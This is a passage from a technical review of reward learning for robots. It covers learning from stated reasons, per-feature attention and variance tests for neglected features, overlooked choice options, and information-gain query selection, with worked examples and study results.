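The 2024 method needs a list of features whose values a program can swap. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that robots often have no such list. Their method, ReCouPLe, learns from reasons given in ordinary language.

Learning from people's reasons addresses the problem of accidental correlations. Suppose someone teaches a robot to pick up boxes large enough for toys, and in every training example the large box is red and the small one is blue. The robot could learn to prefer red instead, and would then pick a small red box over a large blue one. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", the robot has evidence that the preference is about size.

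A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, and the task description into another, θ. A neural network turns each behaviour τ into a third list of the same length, φ(τ). Only this network changes during training. The reward, φ(τ)·θ, is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in φ(τ) and θ.

ReCouPLe splits φ(τ) into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a part at right angles to it:

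φ∥ = (φ(τ)·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ(τ) − φ∥

The reward then splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ, which the reason explains, and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ, which it doesn't.

Suppose each list has two numbers, the reason "it is larger" is (1, 0), and the task is (0.8, 0.6). A network that relies on colour might represent picking up the large red box as (1, 3) and the small blue one as (1, 0). The rewards are then 2.6 and 0.8. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the person's choice a probability of 0.86, so ordinary training would correct the network very little. But r∥ is 0.8 for both boxes, so size explains none of the difference in reward, which comes entirely from r⊥.

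The loss penalizes such cases:

L = L_reason + λ₁L_rest + λ₂L_ratio

- L_reason is the usual loss for choices, calculated from r∥ alone. In the example, r∥ gives the chosen box a probability of only 0.5, so this loss is 0.69.
- L_rest has two versions. The equality version is (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))², or 1.8² = 3.24 in the example, which pushes r⊥ to be the same for both behaviours. The inequality version pushes the difference in r∥ to be larger than the difference in r⊥, and adds the usual loss for the total reward.
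- L_ratio applies when r∥ makes up more than a set share of the total, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥|). It stops the network from squeezing everything it knows into the direction of the reason.

The equality version, like the swaps in the 2024 method, assumes that whatever the person left out had no effect on the choice. The inequality version assumes only that it had less effect than the stated reason, which fits the traveller who chose JetBlue despite the price.

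Colour can still end up in r∥ when people give a reason. If red and large always go together, the network could store redness in the direction for "larger" without increasing the loss. Hwang and colleagues' main tests make this harder by training on several tasks at once. In simulated scenes with two cubes, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it in a bin. The reason was the same for both tasks, so redness could not explain both sets of choices.

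The researchers then swapped the colours and checked how often each learned reward ranked the right behaviour higher. The table shows results for training on two tasks at a time, with either a short description of the cubes or camera images as input:

| Training method | Pick (description) | Place (description) | Pick (images) | Push (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 60% | 82% | 17% | 67% |
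| Reason as an extra feature question | 62% | 80% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 82% | 94% | 71% | 99% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 63% | 81% | 43% | 93% |

The second row is an adaptation of the 2024 method that leaves out the swaps because there are no listed features to swap, so the comparison tests ReCouPLe against only part of the earlier method.

ReCouPLe's improvement also seems to depend on what it assumes about the things a reason leaves out. Hwang and colleagues tested this by removing L_rest, so that the network was still given the reason but training assumed nothing about the rest. Average accuracy after the colour swap on the two tasks with descriptions fell from 87% to 73%, barely better than the 71% for choices alone.

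The equality version did best with the cubes, where size was always the only reason. In another test, the background colour was the misleading feature and each of the two tasks had four or five possible reasons. The inequality version ranked 79% and 90% of pairs correctly in that test, compared with 71% and 76% for the equality version. So the equality version's stricter assumption about silence works better when there is only one reason, and the inequality version's looser assumption works better when there are several.

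Reasons also helped somewhat with a new task. After training on pushing, pushing past a wall, and picking and placing past a wall, the equality version ranked 66% of pairs correctly for picking and placing without a wall, compared with 55% for training on choices alone. Not every choice needed a reason, since accuracy on picking up the larger cube fell only from 82% to 78% when just a quarter of the pairs had one.

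Programs, rather than people, generated these reasons. For the cubes, the program repeated "the cube is larger", except in a further test where it used one of 16 paraphrases. The paraphrases slightly improved the results for the equality version. For most of the other tasks, a program calculated how much each part of the reward favoured the chosen behaviour, then picked one part as the reason with a probability proportional to the exponential of that amount. Like people, this simulated user sometimes gives a minor reason, but it always names something that affects the reward. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from real people may be noisy or expensive to collect.

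### When silence misleads

In some conversations, a teacher's silence about a feature suggests that it has little value, rather than that it is irrelevant. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), a teacher watched a learner collect coloured shapes and sent messages about which ones were valuable. Silence about a shape in that game was a sign that it wasn't worth collecting, so one computer learner lowered its estimate for every feature the teacher didn't mention. With live teachers, this learner earned 42.8% of the highest possible score, compared with 34.7% for one that took messages literally and 44.3% for human learners. Part of its advantage over the literal learner may have come from also treating a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as praise.

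These inferences assume that the person is trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when that assumption is wrong. For example, a robot might watch someone walk along a path beside a lawn. If it assumes the person is teaching, it will conclude that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher who wanted to show that the grass was allowed would have walked on it. But someone who is just going home might take the path whether or not walking on the grass is allowed.

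There is a proof that, under fairly general assumptions, treating a teacher as someone who isn't teaching never has worse results than treating someone who isn't teaching as a teacher. A "literal" robot, which assumes that people aren't teaching, is by definition the best one for people who aren't, and it gets results at least as good with people who are. In data from 60 people who moved through a grid, the literal robot inferred the reward slightly more accurately than a robot that assumed teaching, even from people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not significant. One reason may be that only 70% of those trying to teach behaved more like the model's teachers than like people acting for themselves.

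Those people taught through movements rather than words. Someone who gives a reason is more clearly trying to explain, so an agent has better grounds for learning from what they leave out. But the agent still has to allow for people who explain badly.

People seem to know their own reasons fairly well, at least when someone asks about each feature. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, with nine features each. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The correlation between these reported weights and the weights that best explained each person's choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Earlier studies mostly found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*.

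This is encouraging, but the participants had all nine features in front of them. Someone who gives a reason unprompted also has to think of the features. Merker and colleagues note that people can attend to only so much at once while teaching, and the same probably applies to explaining. A person may say they chose a film for its plot because the plot is easy to name, even if the cinematography mattered just as much. A swap would then teach the agent that they don't care how a film looks.

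Even a complete and honest reason can mislead if the preference doesn't break down into separate features. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no preference about colour, size or bounciness on their own. A preference for one feature can also depend on another. Suppose someone likes green mushrooms only when they are small, and picks a small green one over a large red one "because it's green". Swapping the sizes produces a large green mushroom, which the person would not want.

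Peng and colleagues also warn that swapping may be difficult in text, because a program can't simply exchange the toxicity of two replies. Language models make this easier. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model removes one trait from a reply while preserving the unrelated content as far as possible, and returns nothing if it can't make a suitable edit. Traits such as tone or level of detail may require changes throughout the text, which makes it harder to be sure that only the intended trait has changed.

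People can also choose the features themselves. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), they can name aspects of a robot's behaviour, such as speed or safety, in their own words and say which of two runs was better in each respect. The reward model learns a separate score for each aspect and doesn't have to treat unmentioned aspects as irrelevant.

A speaker can also cancel an unwanted implication by adding that they don't mean to imply it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. For example, someone might say that they chose a mushroom for its colour but that weight matters to them too. People will do this only if they realize what the agent would otherwise conclude, so it would help if the agent told them its conclusion before acting on it.

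## Telling indifference from inattention in demonstrations

People who demonstrate a task rarely explain each movement, so a robot has to infer what they cared about from the movements. In the coffee example from *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the arm might pass the laptop at 10 cm in one demonstration and 40 cm in the next, because the person either didn't care about the distance or wasn't paying attention to it. Merker and colleagues, who presented this work at Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026, designed a method in which the robot detects features that vary like this, names them to the person and asks for new demonstrations.

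### One attention weight for each feature

The usual choice model has a single number, β, for how reliably a person picks the best path. It can't describe someone who is careful about the cup and careless about the laptop. Merker and colleagues therefore give every feature its own attention weight:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(ξ))

As before, φ₁(ξ) is the amount of the first feature in the path and w₁ is the person's preference about that feature. The attention weight β₁ is never negative.

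Suppose a person can choose between two paths that keep the cup equally level, but one scores 2 units higher on distance from the laptop.

| Preference for distance (w) | Attention (β) | Chance of taking the wider path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Because the model multiplies attention by preference, halving the attention a person pays to a feature has the same effect on their demonstrations as halving the strength of their preference. If they pay no attention to the laptop, it drops out of the formula, and a preference of 1, 10 or −10 would make the demonstrations equally probable. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help distinguish these preferences. A standard learner assumes equal attention to every feature, so it would conclude that the laptop doesn't matter to the person.

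### Measuring how much a feature varies

Merker and colleagues start from the idea that people who are controlling a feature keep it about the same from one demonstration to the next. For each feature, the robot computes the variance across the n demonstrations:

s² = Σ (φ(ξⱼ) − average of φ)² / (n − 1), with the sum running over the demonstrations ξⱼ

The result means little by itself, because features differ in scale and natural variation. For comparison, the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to some features and ignore the rest, covering every combination (16 for four features). Each simulated demonstrator produces 20 paths. A program then draws ten of these at random, computes the variance of each feature, and repeats this 500 times. This gives each feature two reference distributions, one from the demonstrators who attended to it and one from those who ignored it. Both roughly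 follow a scaled chi-squared distribution, as sample variances do when the underlying values follow a bell curve.

Suppose that the distance to the laptop has a typical variance of 0.05 when people attend to it and 0.30 when they ignore it. With ten demonstrations, the odds of "ignored" against "attended" are

odds = (0.05 / 0.30)^4.5 · exp(4.5 · s² · (1/0.05 − 1/0.30)) ≈ 0.000315 · exp(75 · s²)

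where 4.5 is half of n − 1, and the two explanations were equally likely beforehand.

| Observed variance | Odds of "ignored" against "attended" |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | about 0.006 |
| 0.12 | about 2.5 |
| 0.20 | about 1,000 |

The two explanations are equally likely at a variance of about 0.11. If the robot always accepted the likelier one, it would wrongly flag an attended feature as ignored about 2% of the time and miss an ignored feature about 5% of the time. With only three demonstrations, these error rates would rise to about 12% and 30%, so the test needs more than a few demonstrations.

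The robot compares whole sets of features that the person may have neglected. If the cup's tilt had the same two references and an observed variance of 0.04, and the laptop's distance had a variance of 0.12, the probability that the person neglected only the laptop would be 71%. The probability that they neglected neither would be 28%, and the two sets that include the tilt would have a combined probability of 1%.

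The robot picks the most likely set, here the laptop alone, and then treats it as certain, which can harm learning. In their October 2026 follow-up on preference queries, Merker and colleagues found that wrongly flagging a feature initially made the learned reward worse, because the robot discarded what the demonstrations had correctly taught it.

### Why strong odds are not enough

Odds of 1,000 to 1 are good evidence that the person was not controlling the distance to the laptop, but they don't show whether the person was indifferent or inattentive, because both fit the "ignored" reference equally well.

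Suppose that before any demonstrations the robot gives a probability of 50% to a person who cares and attends, 30% to one who cares but doesn't attend, and 20% to one who doesn't care:

| Observed variance | Cares and attends | Cares but doesn't attend | Doesn't care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.04 | 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.12 | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| 0.20 | under 1% | 60% | 40% |

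Inattention starts out one and a half times as likely as indifference and remains so however large the variance. Only new information, such as the person's answer to a question, can change that ratio.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person's behaviour as the output of a planner, which turns a reward function into actions and includes the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward, just as an attention weight of zero makes behaviour independent of the reward for a single feature. Even an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could therefore not infer the reward function from behaviour alone.

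Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a person moves the coffee far from the laptop. They might want it there, or they might want it close and reliably do the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the second explanation, absurd as it sounds, takes only slightly more code to describe than the first. They conclude that a learner needs some assumptions about how people plan that it cannot get from observation.

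Merker and colleagues make at least two assumptions about people. Because attention weights can't be negative, their model rules out someone who reliably does the opposite of what they want. They also assume that people attend to a feature when the robot asks them to, and the next step of the method depends on this.

### Combining the old and new demonstrations

The robot names the feature with a fixed phrase, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". The person then gives new demonstrations with that feature in mind. If they now keep well away from the laptop, the robot can infer that they care about the distance. If the distance still varies widely even when they are thinking about it, they are probably indifferent.

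Merker and colleagues give the two batches opposite attention weights:

| Demonstrations | Attention to the laptop | Attention to the other features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Low | High |
| New | High | Low |

The robot then looks for one set of preferences that makes all the demonstrations most probable, using each batch's attention weights. If it treated both batches alike, the original demonstrations would pull its estimate of the laptop preference towards zero. The new ones might also make the preference for a level cup seem weaker, since a person who is thinking about the laptop may be less careful with the cup.

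However, the request itself can influence the demonstrations. An indifferent person may assume that the robot wouldn't ask about the laptop unless it mattered, and avoid the laptop to be helpful. The robot would then learn a preference the person never had. Merker and colleagues suggest, as a later improvement, that the robot first ask whether the feature matters and collect demonstrations only if it does. This seems clearly better, because saying "no" takes much less effort than guiding a robot arm across a table three more times.

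### Results in simulation

The main simulation used the coffee task. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four relevant features, then up to five new demonstrations. Merker and colleagues compared their method with two that queried features at random, one that queried the right features but weighted all demonstrations equally, and one that was given the neglected features in advance. They measured success by normalized reward, averaged over the 20 test paths that the learned reward ranked highest.

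When the person had neglected one feature, the method beat random questions whichever of the four features it was. It usually did better when the person had neglected two, though by how much depended on the pair. Demonstrators who ignored height above the table still produced paths that scored well from the start, because attending to the other three features happened to keep the cup low too. Neglecting a feature therefore doesn't always do harm, so a robot with limited time might ask first about the features where a mistake would be serious.

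The researchers then added four objects that didn't matter, one of them an apple. An indifferent person's distance from the apple varies a lot, so without a filter the robot would keep asking about the apple. A language model removed these features before the variance test, and the method still did at least as well as asking random questions in every case.

These results show that the procedure works when its assumptions hold. The simulated people fit those assumptions more closely than real people do, because they followed the same choice model that produced the reference variances and completely ignored the features they neglected.

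### The study with a real arm

Twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand to show it how to carry a mug across a table. Merker and colleagues told the participants all four goals: the mug should stay upright and low over the table, and the arm should keep its distance from both the laptop and any people. Each participant taught the robot in three conditions, in varying order. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the rollout condition, it first carried the mug the way it had learned. In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about.

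In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for a robot that had not learned how to handle its distance from people and three for one that had not learned how to handle its distance from the laptop. They gave 216 demonstrations in all.

The study tested only the last part of the method. The researchers gave every participant the same initial demonstrations, and the explanation always named the right feature. Participants therefore filled gaps in demonstrations they hadn't given themselves, and the variance test played no role. The researchers also told everyone to pursue all four goals, so the study couldn't show whether the method detects when someone is indifferent.

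| Condition | Average change in normalized reward | Workload score | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The explanation condition did significantly better than each of the others (p < 0.001). The improvement was small, about 2% of the range between the worst and best test paths, but without an explanation the new demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse.

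This comparison gave the explanation condition an extra advantage, however, because the robot used the special attention weights only in that condition and treated all demonstrations alike in the other two. When the researchers removed the weights from the explanation condition, its result fell to −0.017, almost the same as the others. When they used the weights in all three conditions, the explanation condition still tended to do best, but the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183).

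Merker and colleagues argue that only an explanation justifies the special weights, because without one the robot can't know what people were attending to. This is reasonable, and a robot in a home would use the explanation and the weights together. The study is good evidence for that combination, but weak evidence that explanations make the demonstrations themselves more useful. With 12 participants, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

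The explanations did change what people did. Merker and colleagues measured how much the participants differed from one another on the features that the robot had not named:

| Feature not named | Spread with explanation ÷ spread unguided, people task | Spread with explanation ÷ spread unguided, laptop task |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 3.36 | (named) |
| Distance from people | (named) | 1.98 |
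| Height above the table | 1.51 | 1.12 |
| Uprightness of the mug | 1.85 | 2.06 |

People seem to have been less careful about the other goals, which fits the assumption behind the attention weights. But the researchers had told them to give a demonstration that "explicitly focuses on just what the robot doesn't understand". A robot's owner at home, with hot coffee in the cup, might be less willing to let the cup tilt.

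The average barely changed on the feature that the robot did name, but participants differed more from one another on it than they did in either of the other conditions. The standard deviation rose from 0.022 in the unguided condition to 0.099 for distance from people, and from 0.062 to 0.137 for distance from the laptop. Merker and colleagues found that people had understood the request in two ways. Some showed the robot how to work at a safe distance from the laptop and came closer to it than before, while others kept as far away as they could.

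The robot's question was itself underspecified. "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop" identifies the feature but doesn't specify whether people should show the smallest acceptable distance or the ideal one. These two kinds of demonstration shift the learned reward in opposite directions, which may be one reason the improvement was so small. The researchers suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour to the request.

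Participants also reported what they had emphasized. The published chart takes some interpreting, but together with the text it implies these counts, out of 24 tasks per condition:

| Condition | Only the feature the robot had not learned | That feature and others | Only other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Rollout | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Explanation | 12 | 11 | 1 |

With an explanation, people emphasized the right feature in 23 of the 24 tasks. After watching the robot, they did so in 15, fewer than the 20 with no guidance. Watching a flawed run apparently led some people to the wrong diagnosis. Participants in Peng's pilot had a similar problem when they saw a robot fail without seeing a successful run to compare it with.

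Even so, as many people preferred the rollout as the explanation (Merker and colleagues). One participant who preferred the rollout liked being able to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". Workload did not differ significantly (p = 0.48), nor did the time per demonstration, which averaged 15 to 17 seconds. An explanation may give people less to think about, but they still have to push the arm across the table. It could save effort if it let people give fewer demonstrations, but everyone in this study had to give the same number.

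### When attention and variance come apart

There is good evidence that attention reduces variance, at least for new movements. *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* (Osu, Morishige and colleagues, 2015) reviews studies in which people's movements varied less in the respects that mattered for the task. Its own experiments show that practice weakens this pattern. Participants moved a hand through several targets until they had succeeded 50 times. Early on, their paths typically varied more between the targets than at them. With practice, the paths between the targets became more uniform too, although the task didn't require it. The difference in variation shrank significantly from start to end in five of the six tasks.

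Someone who has carried coffee across the same table for years may keep the cup about the same distance from the laptop every time, purely out of habit. The robot would conclude that the person was attending to the distance and learn the habit as a preference. It would never ask whether the distance matters, because it treats low variance as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The same could happen with a person who doesn't notice the laptop. If they plan as though it weren't there, as the research on construals suggests, they may take the same short route each time. Merker's simulated demonstrators choose at random among paths that serve their other goals about equally well, so they vary widely on the features they ignore, but real people may not vary so widely.

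The agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat attention as inattention. A careful person may leave 40 cm when there is room and 15 cm when there isn't, or keep away from the laptop only when the cup is full. The high variance would then reflect attention to the circumstances. This mistake is probably less harmful, since it leads the agent to ask an unnecessary question and the person's answer can correct it, whereas a wrong "attended" label goes unnoticed.

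Merker and colleagues also hope to detect features that people had no chance to demonstrate, such as avoiding an obstacle at the edge of the table. But the distance to such an obstacle may hardly vary, whatever the person wants. If the reference demonstrations came from a more varied scene, the robot would wrongly conclude that the person had controlled this distance. If they came from the same scene, the two references would look much alike, and the robot could learn little from the variance.

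The method also treats the features' variances as independent, although features often vary together. If a laptop sits in front of a person, for example, a demonstrator who steers clear of the person also steers clear of the laptop. The model assumes that attention is either high or low and stays the same throughout a session. But attention may shift within a single demonstration, for instance if the demonstrator watches the cup at first and notices the laptop only halfway across.

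The method also assumes that the robot has a list of possible features in advance, so it can't discover that the person was steering around a puddle if nobody had listed puddles. The language model then removes the features it considers irrelevant. In the simulations, its instructions were to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and to drop any doubtful ones. This spares people pointless questions, but the robot never asks about unusual preferences. If someone is allergic to apples and doesn't want the cup near one, the filter will probably remove the feature that matters most to them. Banerjee and colleagues' method also needs an advance list of the kinds of object that a driver may tend to notice or overlook.

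### Options the person never considered

Attention weights describe a person who considers every path but gives too little weight to some features, but people may also overlook some paths. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye, and never notices the cheaper, larger packet on the shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

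The researchers call this choice set misspecification, meaning that the robot is wrong about the set of options the person chose from. They simulated it in four grid worlds with lava, where a person demonstrated the best route they had considered. For each kind of mistake, they ran 24 cases and measured regret, which is how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options:

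| Did the person consider the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't consider | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person didn't consider | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The first two figures are mirror images because swapping the robot's set with the person's set turns a loss into an equal gain, provided the person would still make the same choice. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so many errors did no harm, but a few cases in the last row did severe harm. In one example, the person had two bad routes in mind and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set contained that route and several better ones, but not the worse one. The robot concluded that the person wanted a long walk through lava,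 when the person wanted to avoid it.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume the person chose from a large set of options, which makes the mistake in the last row less likely. A large set usually includes the worse options that the person rejected, and those rejections are evidence of what the person prefers. But assuming a large set wouldn't help with the peanut shopper. She noticed only one packet, so she rejected nothing, and a robot can't learn anything about what she likes from her choice.

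The coffee robot faces the same risk. Suppose it doesn't occur to a person that the arm can lift the cup over a monitor, so they always guide it past the laptop at about 10 cm. The distance barely varies, so the robot finds no sign that the person is neglecting it. Because the robot counts the wider paths among the person's options, it may conclude that they like having coffee near the laptop.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, show how a learner can sometimes avoid such mistakes. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realize she can walk through it, so she settles for fast food. The researchers turned this into three grids, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. A simulated person who preferred pink but didn't notice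 the passages reached pink in one grid and went to yellow in the other two. A standard learner confidently inferred that this person preferred yellow, while a learner that also accounted for what the person might have overlooked correctly inferred pink.

The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people, and 70% also answered pink. In the three easier cases, where the person preferred the goal they visited more often, at least 98% answered correctly. Participants had some help, because the instructions warned them that people might not be paying attention to the passages. A robot would need a similar hint about what people tend to overlook.

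One grid made the right answer possible because the person could reach the pink goal there without using a passage. The oversight made no difference in that grid, so the choice reflected what the person wanted. A robot could look for scenes like this or ask for them. For example, it could move the laptop to the middle of an otherwise empty table and ask for one more demonstration with an empty cup. The person would then have little else to think about and plenty of room to go around the laptop.

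## Choosing the next question and how to put it

Another demonstration takes effort, and the person may neglect the same feature again. A preference query takes less effort because the person only has to choose between two behaviours. But the robot has to find two behaviours worth comparing, and many pairs are not. When the owner chose a ceramic mug with a handle over a glass tumbler without one, the robot could not tell whether the material or the handle had decided the choice.

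### Expected information gain

A common way to pick a pair is to estimate how much the answer will reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward. This quantity is the expected information gain. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as one uncertainty minus another:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w), with the average running over the candidate rewards w

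H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the person picks one option with probability p, then H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when both options are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. H(answer) measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. H(answer | w) measures how unsure the person would be if w were their reward. The best questions therefore have answers that are hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to give.

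Suppose the robot considers only two rewards and finds them equally likely. Either the owner cares only about ceramic, with weights (2, 0), or only about handles, with weights (0, 2).

| Options | Chance of the first option, if only ceramic matters | Chance of the first option, if only handles matter | Robot's uncertainty | Owner's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramic mug with handle, glass tumbler without | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
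| Ceramic beaker without handle, glass mug with one | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Two identical ceramic mugs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot should ask the owner to choose between the beaker and the glass mug. Whichever the owner picks, the probability of the reward that fits the choice rises from 50% to 88%. The information gain is less than one bit because the model allows for people sometimes picking the option they like less.

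An older method, called volume removal, scores a question only by how evenly the robot expects the answers to split. It therefore scores a pointless question about two identical mugs as highly as the one about the beaker, because the robot expects a half-and-half split on both. In practice, the method tends to produce pairs that people can hardly tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that knows only that the user's ideal speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would halve the range, but only if the user could tell the two speeds apart.

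Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people who watched a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05). In simulations in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), information gain led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, which may be why easier questions help.

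The robot chooses one question at a time instead of planning the whole series. Bıyık and colleagues prove that if it chooses from a fixed list of pairs and asks about 2.3 times as many questions as the best possible series, it learns at least 90% as much. In their stopping rule, each question has a penalty, for example for the person's time, and the robot stops when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. The penalty can be smaller for pairs that differ mainly in one feature, since these may be easier to interpret.

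The robot estimates the gain from a question using its current belief about the reward, so the estimate can be wrong when that belief is wrong. Suppose someone's demonstrations neglected the laptop, and the robot concluded that distance from the laptop has a weight of about zero. The robot then expects the person to find two paths that differ only in this distance equally attractive, like the identical mugs. It therefore estimates almost no gain from asking the person to choose between them, even though this is the question it most needs to ask to correct the weight.

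### Correcting the belief before asking

Merker and colleagues address this problem in *Asking Smarter Questions*. The robot starts with a belief based on demonstrations and sorts the features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. It uses the variance test from their earlier work to find the neglected ones and a language model to find the irrelevant ones. It then edits its belief differently for each group:

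| Group | Best guess of the weight | Confidence in the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | As learned from the demonstrations | As learned from the demonstrations |
| Neglected | Zero | None |
| Irrelevant | Zero | High |

To make these edits, the robot first approximates its belief by a bell curve with a mean and a precision, which is the inverse of the variance. For a neglected feature, it sets the precision to zero, which flattens the curve and makes every weight within the allowed range equally plausible. For an irrelevant feature, it keeps the weight near zero, with a precision that depends on how many times out of ten the language model calls the feature irrelevant. If all ten answers do, the precision is about the same as for a typical well-taught weight. If only seven do, it is 70% of that.

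After these edits, a robot that chooses questions by information gain will favour ones about neglected features without needing an extra rule. Suppose the robot knows that keeping the cup more level is worth 2 points of reward to the person. It doesn't know whether they want the arm farther from a bystander or closer, so passing farther away could be worth 2 points or −2.

| How path A differs from path B | Chance of A, if the person wants distance | Chance of A, if the person wants closeness | Information gain |
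|---|---|---|---|
| Cup more level | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Farther from the bystander | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Cup more level and farther from the bystander | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The robot therefore asks about two paths that differ only in distance from the bystander. The question would be worse if the cup's tilt also differed, because someone who wants a path close to the bystander would find that their preferences about distance and tilt cancel out, and would have to guess.

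The robot can also explain its question by naming the neglected feature and adding, "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." When it does, it sets the attention weights of all other features to zero, so it treats the answer as evidence about the named feature alone.

### Results in simulation

Merker and colleagues reused the simulated coffee task and added a second task, in which the arm carries a pointed utensil past a stove. Both tasks had four relevant features and four distractors. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, and the researchers tried all 20 combinations. The standard method also chose queries by information gain, but it started from the uncorrected belief.

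On average, the corrected belief beat the standard method by 13.0% in normalized reward after five queries and by 11.3% after ten. The largest difference, 30.8%, came after four queries in the stove task, when the demonstrations had not accounted for either the distance from a person or whether the utensil pointed at that person.

Most of the benefit seems to come from discarding what the robot had wrongly learned about neglected features. A version that only held the irrelevant features near zero beat the standard method by less than the full method did. Another version aimed its queries at the neglected features but kept the uncorrected belief, and it also learned more slowly than the full method. The bell curve by itself made the results slightly worse, so it doesn't explain the improvement.

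The researchers also ran some of the learned behaviour on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. When the demonstrations had neglected the knife's distance from a cat, ten standard queries were not enough to correct this, and the arm carried the knife much closer to the cat than it did with the corrected belief.

### The study with twelve people

Twelve participants then answered queries about the coffee task under four conditions, with or without the corrected belief and with or without explanations. In each condition, every participant answered ten queries for a robot that had not learned about the laptop and ten for one that had not learned about the person, for a total of 80 queries each.

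| Condition | Average workload (0–100) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Corrected belief | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanations | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The corrected belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). Each alone helped about equally. Compared with having neither, the average improvement was 1.4 times its standard deviation across participants for the corrected belief, 1.6 times for explanations and 5.8 times for both. The 5.8 is extremely high, but it measures how consistent the improvement was from person to person, not how much better the robot behaved. The improvement was consistent partly because the study gave everyone the same goals and started every robot from the same demonstrations.

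Explanations reduced participants' workload, and participants found explained queries easier to answer and understood their purpose better. Explanations did not significantly strengthen participants' sense that the queries covered the important parts of the task (p = 0.113). Participants tended to rank the conditions with explanations higher, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.231).

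Answering queries was also much less physically demanding than giving demonstrations. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for a different group who had guided a real arm in Merker's earlier study. Overall workload did not differ significantly, so choosing between paths may take about as much thought as showing one.

The study made teaching the robot easier than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers told participants the four objectives, repeated them before each condition and showed three examples of good paths. They gave the system the true sorting of the features, and a simulated person had supplied the initial demonstrations. The study therefore shows that people who know what they want can convey it better when the robot correctly identifies the gap. It doesn't show what happens when the robot names the wrong feature or the person has no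 opinion about it.

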